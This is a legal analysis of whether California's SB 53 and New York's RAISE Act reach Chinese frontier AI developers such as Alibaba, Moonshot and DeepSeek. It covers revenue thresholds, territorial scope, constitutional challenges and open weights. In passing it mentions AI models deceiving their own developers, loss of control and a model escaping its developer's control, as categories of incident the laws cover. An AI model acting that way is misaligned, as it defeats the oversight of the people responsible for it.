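Alibaba reported revenue of about 236 billion yuan for January to March 2025, 248 billion for April to June and 248 billion for July to September. Its total for those nine months was about 732 billion yuan, or $102 billion, far above the $500 million threshold.

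Most of Alibaba's revenue comes from online shopping rather than Qwen, but all of it counts toward the threshold. It also doesn't matter which company in the group trained the model. Even if the developer is a small subsidiary with hardly any sales, its parent and every other company the parent controls are affiliates, so their revenue counts too. Alibaba could get Qwen out of the upper tier only by giving up control of its developer.

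Alibaba's public listing would also slightly reduce the ownership disclosure required in New York. Under the bill text published by the New York State Senate, a developer with a publicly traded parent has to list only owners of 50 percent or more in its disclosure statement, rather than 5 percent or more.

### Moonshot

Moonshot is private and publishes no accounts, but one report suggests that its 2025 revenue was well below $500 million. etnet's *【ＡＩ】月之暗面據報近20天收入超去年全年，將完成新一輪超7億美元融資* (2026), citing the Chinese outlet The Paper, reported in February that Moonshot had taken in more revenue over the previous 20 days than in all of 2025. For 2025 revenue to have exceeded $500 million, Moonshot would have had to take in more than that in those 20 days, an annual rate of about $9 billion. In April its annual run rate was only $200 million, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Moonshot plans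 IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). If etnet's report is even roughly right, Moonshot's 2025 revenue was probably in the low tens of millions of dollars at most.

Moonshot's 2026 revenue is harder to work out. Its run rate rose to $300 million in June and passed $1 billion in August, after the release of Kimi K3. The run rate was still about $1 billion in October, and Moonshot expected it to reach $2 billion by December, according to The Straits Times' *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027*. These figures all come from unnamed people familiar with the company's finances.

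We convert run rates into revenue by dividing the yearly rate for each month by twelve and adding up the months. The table does this for two cases, both of which assume an average yearly rate of $175 million for the first half of the year. In the slow case, sales climb gradually over July and August and then stay at the October level. In the forecast case, they climb faster in the summer and reach Moonshot's own target in December.

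| Months of 2026 | Slow case: average run rate | Slow case: revenue | Forecast case: average run rate | Forecast case: revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to June | $175 million | $88 million | $175 million | $88 million |
| July and August | $575 million | $96 million | $825 million | $138 million |
| September and October | $1,000 million | $167 million | $1,000 million | $167 million |
| November and December | $1,000 million | $167 million | $1,750 million | $292 million |
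| Whole year | | about $520 million | | about $680 million |

So Moonshot probably passes the revenue threshold in calendar 2026 and would be in the upper tier from 1 January 2027, if it has a frontier model by then. The slow case clears the threshold by so little that a weak autumn, or a generous definition of recurring revenue, would put the company back below it. Revenue for 2027 is much less likely to fall short. If sales just stay at the October level, Moonshot will take in about $1 billion that year and be in the upper tier in 2028.

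NDTV Profit repeats a Reuters report that Moonshot was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google for 30 percent of what they earn from hosting K3. Only that share would count as Moonshot's revenue, so the three companies would have to earn about $330 million from hosting K3 to add $100 million to Moonshot's total.

#### Whether Alibaba's or Tencent's revenue counts

Moonshot's investors include Alibaba and Tencent. If either company controlled Moonshot, that company's revenue would count toward the threshold, and Moonshot would already have been far above it in 2025.

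This looks unlikely. The two are competitors, and according to etnet they were jointly leading a funding round in February with other investors. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) adds that a further round in May brought in over $2 billion from Meituan, China Mobile and others. With that many large backers, it is less likely that any one of them controls the company. It is still possible, because shareholder agreements can give a minority investor a veto over budgets or the right to appoint directors, and those agreements are private. An ordinary veto over, say, a sale of the company protects an investor's money without letting it run the business, but a right to choose most of the board could give it control.

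New York's disclosure statement won't help an outsider work out whether a developer passes the revenue threshold, because a company that says it is not large would not file a list of its owners.

wallstreet-online's *50 Milliarden*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Moonshot is about to dissolve its Cayman Islands holding company and move the investors' stakes into its main Chinese company. This would not affect the revenue test if the same people remain in control. It also would not keep earlier investors out of a New York filing, because the filing covers past owners of the developer's predecessors as well.

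### DeepSeek and High-Flyer

DeepSeek has published no revenue total. In March 2025 it calculated that it would have taken in about $562,000 in one day if it had charged full price for everything its models processed, which comes to $205 million over a year. DeepSeek said its real revenue was much lower, since many people used the models free or at a discount. The figure is old, but there is little sign of a sales drive since then. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) describes a company that put research first and built no revenue-generating business in the twelve months before V4's release in April 2026. DeepSeek's own annual sales are very probably below the $500 million threshold.

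It is harder to determine whether High-Flyer is an affiliate of DeepSeek. High-Flyer is a Chinese hedge fund manager that paid for DeepSeek's early work, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also co-founded it. Two companies are affiliates if the same owner controls both, even if neither owns a share in the other, and that owner can be an individual such as Liang.

The evidence that Liang controls DeepSeek is fairly good. ChinaTalk, drawing on the Chinese outlet 36Kr, reports that he negotiated with the head of a large company over an exclusive investment and refused to give up a 20 percent stake. To decide whether he also controls High-Flyer, a regulator would look at who holds the votes and who can replace the managers. Liang could argue that other people run the fund from day to day, but under the securities rules control means the power to direct a company, which a person can hold while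 delegating the daily work. If he holds a majority of the votes in both companies, High-Flyer is an affiliate and its revenue counts toward the threshold.

That revenue might or might not be enough. A fund manager's income is its fees, not the money it invests for clients. Suppose High-Flyer manages $10 billion and charges 1 percent a year plus a fifth of any gains. The yearly charge brings in $100 million. To reach $500 million, it would need another $400 million from its share of gains, which would require gains of $2 billion, a return of 20 percent. Under these assumptions, DeepSeek's legal status would depend on how the Chinese stock market performed. A state might also argue that High-Flyer controls the funds themselves, so their trading gains count as an affiliate's revenue. A much smaller return would then be enough, but this argument treats the clients' money as if it belonged to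 the manager.

New investment in DeepSeek is unlikely to change the answer. ChinaTalk reports that the company opened itself to outside financing in mid-April 2026, and China Money Network put its value at around $74 billion in September, but a valuation doesn't show that anyone has bought a stake. Even if an investor bought 20 percent, the money paid would not be revenue, and Liang would most likely keep control. The investor's own revenue would count only if its rights went well beyond those of an ordinary minority shareholder.

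### No fine below the revenue line

A frontier developer below the revenue threshold still has the basic duties, but neither act fines it for neglecting them. A smaller developer can also fail to publish, fail to report incidents or make false statements, but section 22757.15 of California's law penalizes only "a large frontier developer" for these violations. Section 1427 of New York's law does the same. New York's separate daily penalty for failing to file a disclosure statement doesn't apply to smaller developers either, because they don't have to file one.

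If Moonshot's K3 had been above the compute threshold when it came out in July 2026, Moonshot would have had to publish a transparency report under California's SB 53. If it had published nothing, the attorney general could not have sought a penalty under that law, because Moonshot's 2025 revenue was too low. On 1 January 2027, with the same model, Moonshot would have to publish a frontier AI framework and could be fined for not doing so. It is less clear whether the state could then also fine it for the missing report. The law is most naturally read as applying the developer's size at the time it failed to publish, although the state could argue that the failure continues for as long as the report is missing.

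California lets safety staff who suffer retaliation enforce the law against smaller developers by suing, and a court can award them legal fees. This right is of little use against a company whose safety staff all work in Beijing or Hangzhou.

### Whether California's Unfair Competition Law fills the gap

California's Unfair Competition Law, which is older and much broader, might help. It forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, and courts let plaintiffs use a breach of almost any other law to show that a practice is unlawful. The attorney general can seek an injunction and a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, and district attorneys and some city attorneys can sue too. On this theory, a developer that releases a frontier model without a transparency report violates SB 53, and therefore also the Unfair Competition Law, whatever its revenue.

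The state's argument starts with the text of SB 53, which says that a frontier developer "shall" publish the report, so failing to publish it is unlawful even without a fine. Section 5 of the act adds that its duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law", which included the Unfair Competition Law. California's Supreme Court has also made it hard for defendants to claim an exemption. In *Cel-Tech* (1999) it held that another statute blocks an unfair competition claim only if it actually bars the claim or clearly permits the conduct. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013) it allowed a claim based on violations of a federal banking law, although Congress had repealed customers' right to sue under that law. The legislature knows how to bar such claims, and SB 53 has no clause that does so.

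A developer would reply that the legislature left small companies out of the penalty clause on purpose. In the act's findings, the legislature wrote that the state should track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Using a general statute to fine those companies would undo that choice. It would also let local prosecutors bring what are really SB 53 cases, although only the attorney general can seek penalties under the act itself. The developer also has a good argument from the text. SB 53's section on employee protections makes its remedies cumulative with the "remedies or penalties available under all other laws of this state". The part on transparency has no such sentence, and Section 5 mentions remedies but not penalties.

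The state has the stronger argument, at least if the attorney general brings the case. Excluding a company from a penalty clause does not permit its conduct, and the court drew a similar distinction in *Cel-Tech*. The finding about smaller companies is weaker than it seems, because the legislature still imposed the basic duties on them. A private plaintiff would find it much harder to sue, since the Unfair Competition Law requires one to have lost money or property as a result of the violation, and a missing transparency report rarely causes such a loss.

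The state might not recover much money if it won. One missing report could be a single violation, with a maximum penalty of $2,500. The state could try to count a violation for each Californian who used the model, but courts have wide discretion over the count. The injunction would be more useful, because a developer that ignored an order to publish would be in contempt of court, however small its revenue.

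New York's attorney general has a similar power under section 63(12) of the state's Executive Law, which covers repeated or persistent illegality in running a business. The RAISE Act preserves existing remedies in nearly the same words as SB 53, so the attorney general could make much the same argument. But a single missing report might not count as repeated or persistent. The attorney general would have a stronger case against a developer that released several frontier models without reports or kept ignoring the law after a warning.

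## Deciding whether a service run from China falls within each law

A Chinese company that offers a frontier model to people in New York or California most likely falls within that state's law, even if all its staff and computers are in China. This is true of chat apps and APIs, which give a customer's software paid access to a model. New York's statute nearly settles the point. California's has no territorial clause, so a court would have to set a limit itself, but would probably reach the same result. A model offered only inside China is probably outside both laws.

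Whether a law covers a company is a separate question from whether an American court has power over the company and whether a state could collect a penalty, though commentary often conflates the three. A company can break a law that no court can enforce against it, and the violation may still cause it trouble. Moonshot, for instance, plans to list in Hong Kong, where investors would want to know about any law it was breaking. Conversely, a New York court might have power over Moonshot in a billing dispute with a Brooklyn customer, even though Moonshot's model is too small for the RAISE Act to cover.

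DeepSeek V4-Pro, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max are probably all below the compute threshold, so the examples here assume a later model that exceeds it.

### What "deployed" in New York means

Section 1425 of the RAISE Act limits the law to models "developed, deployed, or operating" at least partly in New York. A company that trains its models in China doesn't develop them in New York, so the law can cover them only if they are deployed or operating at least partly there.

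The act defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party. The definition includes no condition about price, so free apps count as well as paid ones. It also doesn't specify where deployment happens. A Chinese company could argue that it deploys a model in Hangzhou, where its engineers switch the service on. The state would answer that a company makes a model available wherever the people who can use it are.

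The state's reading is much better. If deployment happened only where the engineers or servers were, a San Francisco company with data centers in Texas could sell to millions of New Yorkers without coming under the act. The legislature can hardly have meant to leave out the companies whose practices it was copying into law. New York's highest court read other parts of the General Business Law the same way in *Goshen v. Mutual Life* (2002), when it held that a consumer fraud claim depends on where the customer was deceived, not where the company thought up the scheme. Davis Wright Tremaine also reads the RAISE Act as covering developers that make their models available in New York.

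### An app, an API and a block

When a New Yorker uses the DeepSeek app on her phone, DeepSeek has made the model available to her for use, so the model is deployed partly in New York and the act applies. The act sets no minimum number of users. A court might hesitate to apply it over a single user, but DeepSeek has far more than one. Its app reached the top of Apple's American download chart in January 2025. Governor Hochul banned it from state government devices the next month, but New Yorkers could still use it on other devices.

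The word "operating" adds little here, because the model runs on servers elsewhere and the phone only displays the result. The state would have a better argument about a coding agent that edits files and runs commands on a laptop in Brooklyn. Even then, the company could say that the model runs in China and only its instructions reach the laptop, so the state would be safer relying on "deployed".

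If a Brooklyn firm buys access to the Kimi API and builds the model into its customer-service software, this is an even clearer case of deployment, because the definition expressly includes combining a model with other software. Moonshot also has the firm's billing details, so it can hardly claim not to know where its customer is. The duties fall on Moonshot rather than the Brooklyn firm. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that a company that only builds on someone else's model, including through an API, is not a frontier developer. If the Brooklyn firm were a testing laboratory and Moonshot had given it access mainly to evaluate the model, that would not count as deployment.

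It gets harder if the API customer is in Ohio and sells its software to New Yorkers. Moonshot might not know that anyone in New York uses its model. But section 1425 asks only whether the model is deployed in the state and doesn't say who must have deployed it. Moonshot would probably owe the transparency report and the incident reports. The disclosure statement is different, because section 1428 in the New York State Senate text applies to a large developer that itself develops, deploys or operates a model in the state. Moonshot could argue that the Ohio company did the deploying. (The same wording matters for downloadable weights, where the developer may have no contract with anyone in the chain.)

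Selling through a subsidiary in Singapore would also do little to help a developer avoid coverage, because the company that trained the model is still the frontier developer and the model is still available in New York.

#### Blocking New York addresses

A company can block users by their IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection and gives its rough location. If the block works and the model doesn't reach New York some other way, the company isn't making the model available there, so the act doesn't apply.

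Some New Yorkers would get around the block with a VPN, a service that makes a connection appear to come from somewhere else. The act has no exception for this, and its coverage doesn't depend on whether the developer knows where its users are. But the developer has to make the model available, and arguably it hasn't if it makes a serious effort to keep New Yorkers out. The state would have a much better case if the developer kept charging cards with New York billing addresses or told users how to avoid the block. The developer would also have to accept some errors, because a phone in Manhattan can appear to be in New Jersey.

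Excluding New Yorkers in the terms of service would do much less to take a service outside New York's law. If people in New York can still use the app, the model is available there, whatever the terms permit. Choosing a foreign law doesn't help either. DeepSeek's terms of use selected the law of mainland China in early 2025, but such a clause governs disputes between the company and its users and can't cancel a duty the company owes to the state.

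A block would be a change of policy for DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, which have all offered their chat services to Americans and published API prices in dollars.

#### Models released before the law takes effect

Only new or substantially modified models need a transparency report, so a model released in 2026 doesn't need one in New York merely because it stays available after 1 January 2027. The duty to report incidents would still apply to it from that date.

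This could tempt a company to block users in New York on release day, lift the block a month later, and argue that the model was no longer new. The state would reply that the company was deploying it in New York for the first time. The text doesn't settle this, but a court would probably side with the state, since otherwise any developer could avoid the report by waiting.

### How a court would limit California's law

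California's SB 53 has no territorial clause, so read literally it would cover a company in Hangzhou that trained a frontier model and offered it only to people in China. The legislature did include such a clause in AB 2013, a law on training data that took effect on the same day. Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) describe that law as covering generative AI systems "made available to Californians".

A California court is unlikely to read it that way. The state's courts presume that the legislature didn't intend a statute to govern events outside the state, unless its language, purpose, subject matter or history clearly shows otherwise. To apply this presumption to SB 53, a court has to decide where a violation takes place.

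The leading case is the Supreme Court of California's *Sullivan v. Oracle Corp* (2011). Three people who taught Oracle's customers to use its software lived in Colorado and Arizona but sometimes worked in California, for 20, 74 and 110 days over about four years. They claimed overtime pay, and the court gave different answers for different places:

- For full days and weeks worked in California, the state's overtime law applied. It covered all work done in the state, and the legislature had made no exception for people who lived elsewhere.
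- For work in other states, the teachers relied on the federal overtime law and tried to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law. They pointed out that Oracle had decided not to pay overtime at its headquarters in California. The court said this was not enough, because making a mistaken decision isn't unlawful in itself. The unlawful act was the failure to pay.

The second answer is more useful for SB 53. A Chinese developer would argue that nothing unlawful happened in California, because its engineers trained the model in China, its managers decided there not to write a transparency report, and the website where the report should have appeared is run from there.

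But *Sullivan* gives little weight to where managers made a decision. SB 53 forbids deploying a model without publishing the report first or at the same time. A company that opens its app to Californians deploys the model to them, so if it hasn't published the report, the violation occurs at least partly in California. The state would then not need to overcome the presumption, because it would be applying the law to conduct in California.

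An earlier case, *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), supports this. Brokers in Georgia recorded telephone calls with clients in California without telling them, which was legal under Georgia's law but not California's. The court still applied California's law, because a company that does business in several states normally has to comply with the law of each one.

Another passage of *Sullivan* might give a developer some help, because the court left open whether California's interest in, say, the contents of an out-of-state company's pay stubs would be strong enough to apply its law. A transparency report resembles a pay stub more than overtime pay, since it informs people but doesn't directly protect them. But in *Ward v. United Airlines* (2020), the court held that California's pay-stub law could cover flight crews based in the state, even though the airline had its headquarters in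 Illinois. And SB 53 treats publishing information as the main way to protect the public.

### Which of California's duties have a local connection

A court could decide that one duty applies to a foreign company and another doesn't. The table assumes that the company offers at least one frontier model to Californians and is large enough to owe every duty.

| Duty under SB 53 | Connection to California | Does it probably apply? |
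|---|---|---|
| Transparency report for a model offered to Californians | The company releases the model to people in the state | Yes |
| No false statements about that model's catastrophic risk | Californians read the statement and may rely on it | Yes |
| Report of an incident that harms people in California | The harm | Yes |
| Report of an incident abroad involving the same model | Californians use the model that failed | Probably |
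| Frontier AI framework | It covers models that Californians use, but describes work done in China | Probably |
| Summaries of risks from an unreleased model used only inside the company | None, unless the model causes harm beyond the company | Doubtful |

California's case is weakest in the last row, where a company serves one model to Californians and uses a stronger one only in its own offices in Hangzhou. The state could argue that the legislature must have cared about models used elsewhere, because SB 53 deals with dangers that cross borders, such as a model escaping its developer's control. The act also tells courts to interpret it liberally, but such a general instruction is weak evidence that California meant to regulate what happens inside an office in China. New York's law settles the point in the developer's favor, because it covers only models developed, deployed or operating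 in New York.

Alibaba may have a closer connection to California than the other two companies because its cloud business opened a data center in Silicon Valley in 2015. If Alibaba ran a frontier model there, it would be operating the model in the state, and the presumption would hardly matter.

The presumption against extraterritoriality also limits the Unfair Competition Law, which the state might use against developers below the revenue threshold. *Sullivan* applied the presumption to that law "in full force", so the attorney general would have to show the same local connection in a case brought under it.

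A Chinese company might also argue that Chinese law forbids it to publish some of what California requires. SB 53 lets developers redact documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or the national security of the United States, or to comply with federal or state law. AGORA's copy of the text has no exception for complying with foreign law, and New York's law lists the same exceptions as California's. In many cases the company could rely on the trade-secret exception. Otherwise it would have to violate either Chinese law or the state's law, or withdraw the model from the state.

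### Whether the laws burden commerce too much

A company covered by a statute can still argue that the Constitution bars the state from enforcing it. Courts have inferred a rule, called the dormant Commerce Clause, from Congress's power over trade between the states. Under this rule, a state may not discriminate against that trade or burden it excessively, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject.

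In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected companies' argument that a state law is almost automatically invalid if its practical effect is to control business elsewhere. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens. The state imports almost all its pork, so farmers elsewhere would bear most of the cost. The Court upheld the ban, pointing out that many state laws affect what people do in other states. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023) describes the decision as narrowing the dormant Commerce Clause doctrine.

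The frontier AI laws resemble the pork ban in *Ross* if a state applies them to models offered to its own residents. A developer may have to change its practices in Beijing to sell in California, just as a farmer in Iowa had to change his pens. *Ross* would not protect a state that applied its law to a model offered only in China. In a footnote, the Court distinguished the pork ban from an Illinois law that directly regulated deals wholly outside Illinois between people with no connection to the state.

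Courts can still apply the older balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a law is invalid if its burden on commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. The pork producers' challenge failed under this test too, although the justices disagreed about why. Four said that the producers had not shown a substantial burden. Three, including two of those four, said that judges couldn't weigh money against the moral and health benefits of the ban. A frontier developer would have an even weaker case, since writing a seven-item report costs very little compared with rebuilding barns. A large developer has more to do, but it can use nearly the same documents in both states.

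A company would have a better argument if it could show that either law discriminates in favor of local companies, but neither does. The duties fall most heavily on developers in California. New York does exempt academic research only at colleges in the state, which looks like favoritism. But commercial developers don't obviously compete with that research, and the act says that if a court strikes down one part, the rest survives, so winning on this point would probably not free DeepSeek from its duties.

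#### Trade with foreign countries

*Ross* was about trade between American states. The Court applies a stricter rule to foreign trade, where it also asks whether a state law prevents the United States from speaking with one voice.

The rule comes from *Japan Line v. County of Los Angeles* (1979). Local governments in California had taxed Japanese companies' shipping containers, which were in the state only briefly. Japan already taxed the same containers in full. The Court struck down the tax because it led to double taxation and could provoke Japan to retaliate against American trade.

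A company can publish the same safety document for several regulators, whereas paying tax to one government leaves it with less money to pay another. Overlapping regulation is therefore only weakly comparable to double taxation, though a Chinese developer could object that California, New York, the European Union and China all require different documents.

The "one voice" argument is also weaker than it was in 1979. In *Barclays Bank v. Franchise Tax Board* (1994), the Court upheld California's method of taxing multinational companies despite protests from foreign governments. It held that executive branch statements without the force of law could not invalidate the tax when Congress had chosen not to forbid it. A president's opposition to state AI laws would therefore not be enough by itself to invalidate them.

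### Whether the laws interfere with foreign policy

States may not pursue policies that conflict with U.S. foreign policy. The two modern cases involve state laws aimed at events abroad.

Massachusetts restricted its agencies from buying from companies that did business in Burma. Congress then passed its own sanctions and let the president decide when to tighten or lift them. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down the state law because it undermined the president's control over the sanctions. Requiring a transparency report does not sanction China or take any decision away from the president, so *Crosby* would do little to help a Chinese developer challenge the requirement.

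*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) is closer. California had required insurers doing business in the state to disclose policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, so that Holocaust survivors and their families could make claims. The president had made agreements with European governments to handle those claims through a voluntary system. The Court held, five to four, that California's law interfered with the president's policy. SB 53 similarly requires foreign companies to disclose information and counts their affiliates.

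But the insurance law in *Garamendi* concerned policies sold in Europe decades earlier, while SB 53 covers products that people in California use now. The president's policy in that case also rested on formal agreements with other countries, and a Chinese developer would need a similar agreement to make the same argument. If the United States and China agreed, for example, to exchange reports of AI incidents only in secret between governments, the developer could argue that New York's 72-hour reporting requirement conflicted with that agreement. Without such an agreement, *Garamendi* probably doesn't protect the developer.

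How a state enforces its law could also raise a constitutional problem. Oregon judges once refused to let people in communist countries inherit property, partly because of what the judges thought of those countries' governments. In *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968), the Supreme Court held this unconstitutional even though it conflicted with no treaty. The frontier AI laws treat all nationalities alike. But if an attorney general sued Chinese companies and not American ones that had done the same thing, and gave speeches about the Chinese government, her conduct would give the defendants their best constitutional argument.

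### Whether federal law overrides the state laws

As of early December 2026, federal law had not displaced either act. President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 can't repeal a state law, but it set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. Davis Wright Tremaine called the California and New York acts possible prime targets, but the lawsuits described in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) were against Colorado's AI Act, which Colorado rewrote before any court ruled. The Federal Trade Commission has also proposed a policy statement in which it argues that federal law already overrides some state AI laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House wrote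 to oppose a Utah bill with the same compute threshold, and the bill then died in the state senate.

Congress could override both acts, but it has not passed a comprehensive AI law, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2 December 2026). In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. A House draft from June 2026 proposed a three-year override, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The same two sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That would cover most of what SB 53 and the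 RAISE Act require, although a court might have to decide whether "new" obligations include those in existing laws. In November one of the sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed letting stricter state laws stand, but she has not released the full text. Democrats will control both chambers from January, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and it is not yet clear what they will do about AI.

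## Open weights, and the American companies that host or modify them

Both laws treat publishing a frontier model's weights as deploying the model. A Chinese developer that does this must produce the same documents as a developer that keeps its weights secret. The American companies that store, run or retrain those weights mostly have no duties under either law, because the duties fall on whoever trained the model. If the Chinese developer ignores the laws while an American company sells access to its model, there may be no one in the United States who is required to report to either state about the model.

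Suppose a developer in Hangzhou with $1 billion in revenue trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and publishes the weights. Actual Chinese models were probably trained with far fewer operations. A bank in Manhattan runs one copy on its own machines. An inference company in San Francisco, which runs models and charges for access, serves another copy to its customers. A software firm in Texas retrains a third.

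### Publishing the weights

Neither law exempts open weights. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists only two differences in scope between the laws, and neither concerns open weights. California's legislature was almost certainly aware of open-source developers, since AGORA's copy of SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to take input from "the open-source community" when it reviews the definitions.

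Under both laws, making a model available for copying or modification counts as deploying it. Those words best describe open weights, since a company that sells access to a closed model seldom lets customers copy or modify it. The exception for development and evaluation would not cover a public release, even if the developer called it a research preview.

*SB 53 FAQs*, an explainer on an earlier draft of the California bill, also concludes that open-source developers would have had to comply like other developers. It points to two features that would have made compliance easier. Large developers would have had to describe how they could shut down copies of a model, but only copies they controlled. The state would not have penalized developers for failing to report incidents they couldn't have known about.

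The enacted law has no shutdown provision, but it keeps the second feature in another form. In both states, the reporting deadline starts only once the developer knows of an incident or, in New York, has good reason to believe one has occurred. A company that serves its own model can check its logs for signs of an attack, but the Hangzhou developer can't see what happens on a bank's machines in Manhattan. Neither law requires it to find out, although a large developer's framework must cover how it identifies incidents.

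Two of the four kinds of critical safety incident also fit open weights badly. The first is harm from unauthorized tampering with the weights or theft of them, but little of what people do with the weights is unauthorized when the developer has invited everyone to download and change them. The second is deception, which counts only if the model deceives its own frontier developer. If the Hangzhou model deceives the San Francisco company, that is not an incident under either law. Loss of control that injures someone still counts, as does harm from a catastrophic risk, wherever the copy is running.

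A Chinese model trained with more than 10^26 operations might never be released with open weights. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a policy taking shape in China under which developers could release basic capabilities freely, frontier capabilities would go through a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay inside the country. Such a model is more likely than most to fall into the upper two tiers. If Beijing kept it in China, the questions in the rest of this section would arise only if a copy leaked.

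### Hugging Face and ModelScope

Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on Hugging Face, an American site where developers share models. According to The Decoder, Moonshot also released some of its software for running the model at scale, which makes the model easier for companies to host.

Uploading a frontier model to Hugging Face is very probably deployment in New York. People in New York can download the files as easily as anyone else, so the developer has made the model available to them, just as it would by offering an app there. They can also keep and alter the model, which an app would not let them do.

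The state could also argue, more inventively, that uploading a model to Hugging Face, which was founded in New York, deploys it to a New York company before any user downloads it. Hugging Face is itself a third party, and the uploader gives it files to copy. But the files go to servers that may be anywhere, and a court might see the site as a delivery service rather than a recipient. The state can win without this argument as long as New Yorkers can download the model.

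#### Keeping the weights out of New York

An app developer can block New York addresses, but this works badly for open weights because anyone who downloads the files in New Jersey can pass them on to someone in New York. Hugging Face lets developers approve each person who requests a model, so the Hangzhou developer could refuse New Yorkers. It would also have to forbid everyone else from sharing the files, and the model would then no longer be open in the usual sense.

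The developer could instead exclude New York in its licence. Tencent's licences for some of its Hunyuan models, for example, do not apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. This gives the developer a better argument than an app's terms of service would, because the licence grants permission to use the weights and New Yorkers would not have that permission. But if people in New York can still download the model, it is in fact available there, and a court would probably want the developer to restrict downloads as well.

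#### Publishing only in China

ModelScope is Alibaba's counterpart to Hugging Face. If New Yorkers can download the model from ModelScope, the answer is the same as for Hugging Face, because the definition of "deploy" doesn't depend on where the website is.

Even if the Chinese site admits only users in China, a typical open licence lets anyone redistribute the files, and somebody would probably put a copy of a popular model on Hugging Face within hours. The model would then be available in New York, although its developer hadn't put it there. That copy would bring the model within the act, because section 1425 doesn't require the developer to be the one who deploys the model in the state.

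By then the developer has already released its model. The transparency report was due by the time of release, but the model wasn't in New York then and the act did not apply to it, so the developer could fairly argue that it missed no deadline. The attorney general's best answer is that the original release was also a release in New York, because the licence let anyone in the world copy the files and they were bound to end up there. That is plausible for a permissive licence, but much less so for one that forbids redistribution.

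A California court would look for unlawful conduct connected to the state. A release confined to China is a hard case because the developer uploaded the weights there and an unrelated party made the only copy that Californians can reach. If Californians can download the weights from the developer's own page, the connection to the state is the same as for an app.

### When a New York firm runs the model

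The word "operating" in section 1425 matters for the bank in Manhattan, which runs the model on machines in the state. It hardly matters for an app, because the model runs on the developer's servers. If the bank got its copy from the developer's page, the developer has deployed the model in New York anyway. But if the bank bought its copy from a Japanese software company, and the developer has never offered the model to anyone in New York, the model is still operating there. Read literally, the act then applies to the model and imposes duties on the developer in Hangzhou, which may not know that the bank uses it.

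The disclosure rule in section 1428 of the New York State Senate text supports the literal reading. It binds only a large developer that itself brings a model into the state, while section 1425 does not specify whose conduct must involve New York. Courts usually assume that such a difference in wording is deliberate.

Davis Wright Tremaine describes the law more narrowly, as covering developers who make their models available in New York. That is a sensible summary of the ordinary case, but it omits the word "operating", which would add very little if the law covered only models released in the state by their own developers.

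The developer's best precedent is *Global Reinsurance v. Equitas* (2012), in which New York's highest court refused to apply the state's antitrust law to an arrangement between insurers in London. The New York branch of a German reinsurer had complained that the arrangement cost it money. The court relied on the presumption that New York's laws do not apply outside the state and on the limits of the similar federal antitrust law. It also noted that the London dealings had no particular orientation toward New York, where the reinsurer's branch just happened to be. The Hangzhou developer could likewise argue that the Manhattan bank just happens to be in New York.

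One difference between the cases helps the state. The antitrust law covers restraints on business in the state, and the London arrangement restrained business mainly elsewhere, whereas Section 1425 applies based on where a model is and expressly includes models that operate only partly in New York. That is probably enough to require the incident report, because the state has an obvious interest in what a model does there, but it may not be enough to make a company with no other link to New York write a framework. Each duty also has its own trigger, so the literal reading doesn't make all of them apply.

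| Duty in New York | What triggers it | Does it apply if the bank's copy is the only link? |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | The developer deploys a new or substantially modified model | Doubtful, because the release came before the model reached the state |
| Incident report | The developer learns of an incident involving its model | Probably |
| Frontier AI framework | The developer is large and has a model within the act | Yes on the text, but a court might hesitate |
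| Disclosure statement | The developer itself develops, deploys or operates the model in the state | No |

Stolen weights are a useful test of whether the literal reading is absurd. If a thief takes a model that the developer never released and runs it in Brooklyn, the model is operating in New York, so the act applies to it. That seems harsh on the developer, but the definition of a critical safety incident expressly covers injuries that follow from the removal of a model's weights, so the legislature evidently wanted to hear from developers in this position. The developer wouldn't owe a transparency report, because it hasn't deployed anything.

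### American hosts

The bank and the San Francisco company have no obligations under either law for running the model, because they have not trained a model and so are not frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine likewise excludes from that category companies that only use, deploy, license or host models that others have developed.

American companies have hosted Chinese models since at least January 2025, when Microsoft added DeepSeek's R1 to its Azure cloud. Amazon's cloud soon followed. Fireworks AI, an American company that runs AI models for customers, has hosted Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 under a commercial agreement, according to a Moonshot statement reproduced on a programmer's blog (Willison, 2026). Moonshot has reportedly talked with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about a share of their income from K3, which suggests that hosting is becoming a large business.

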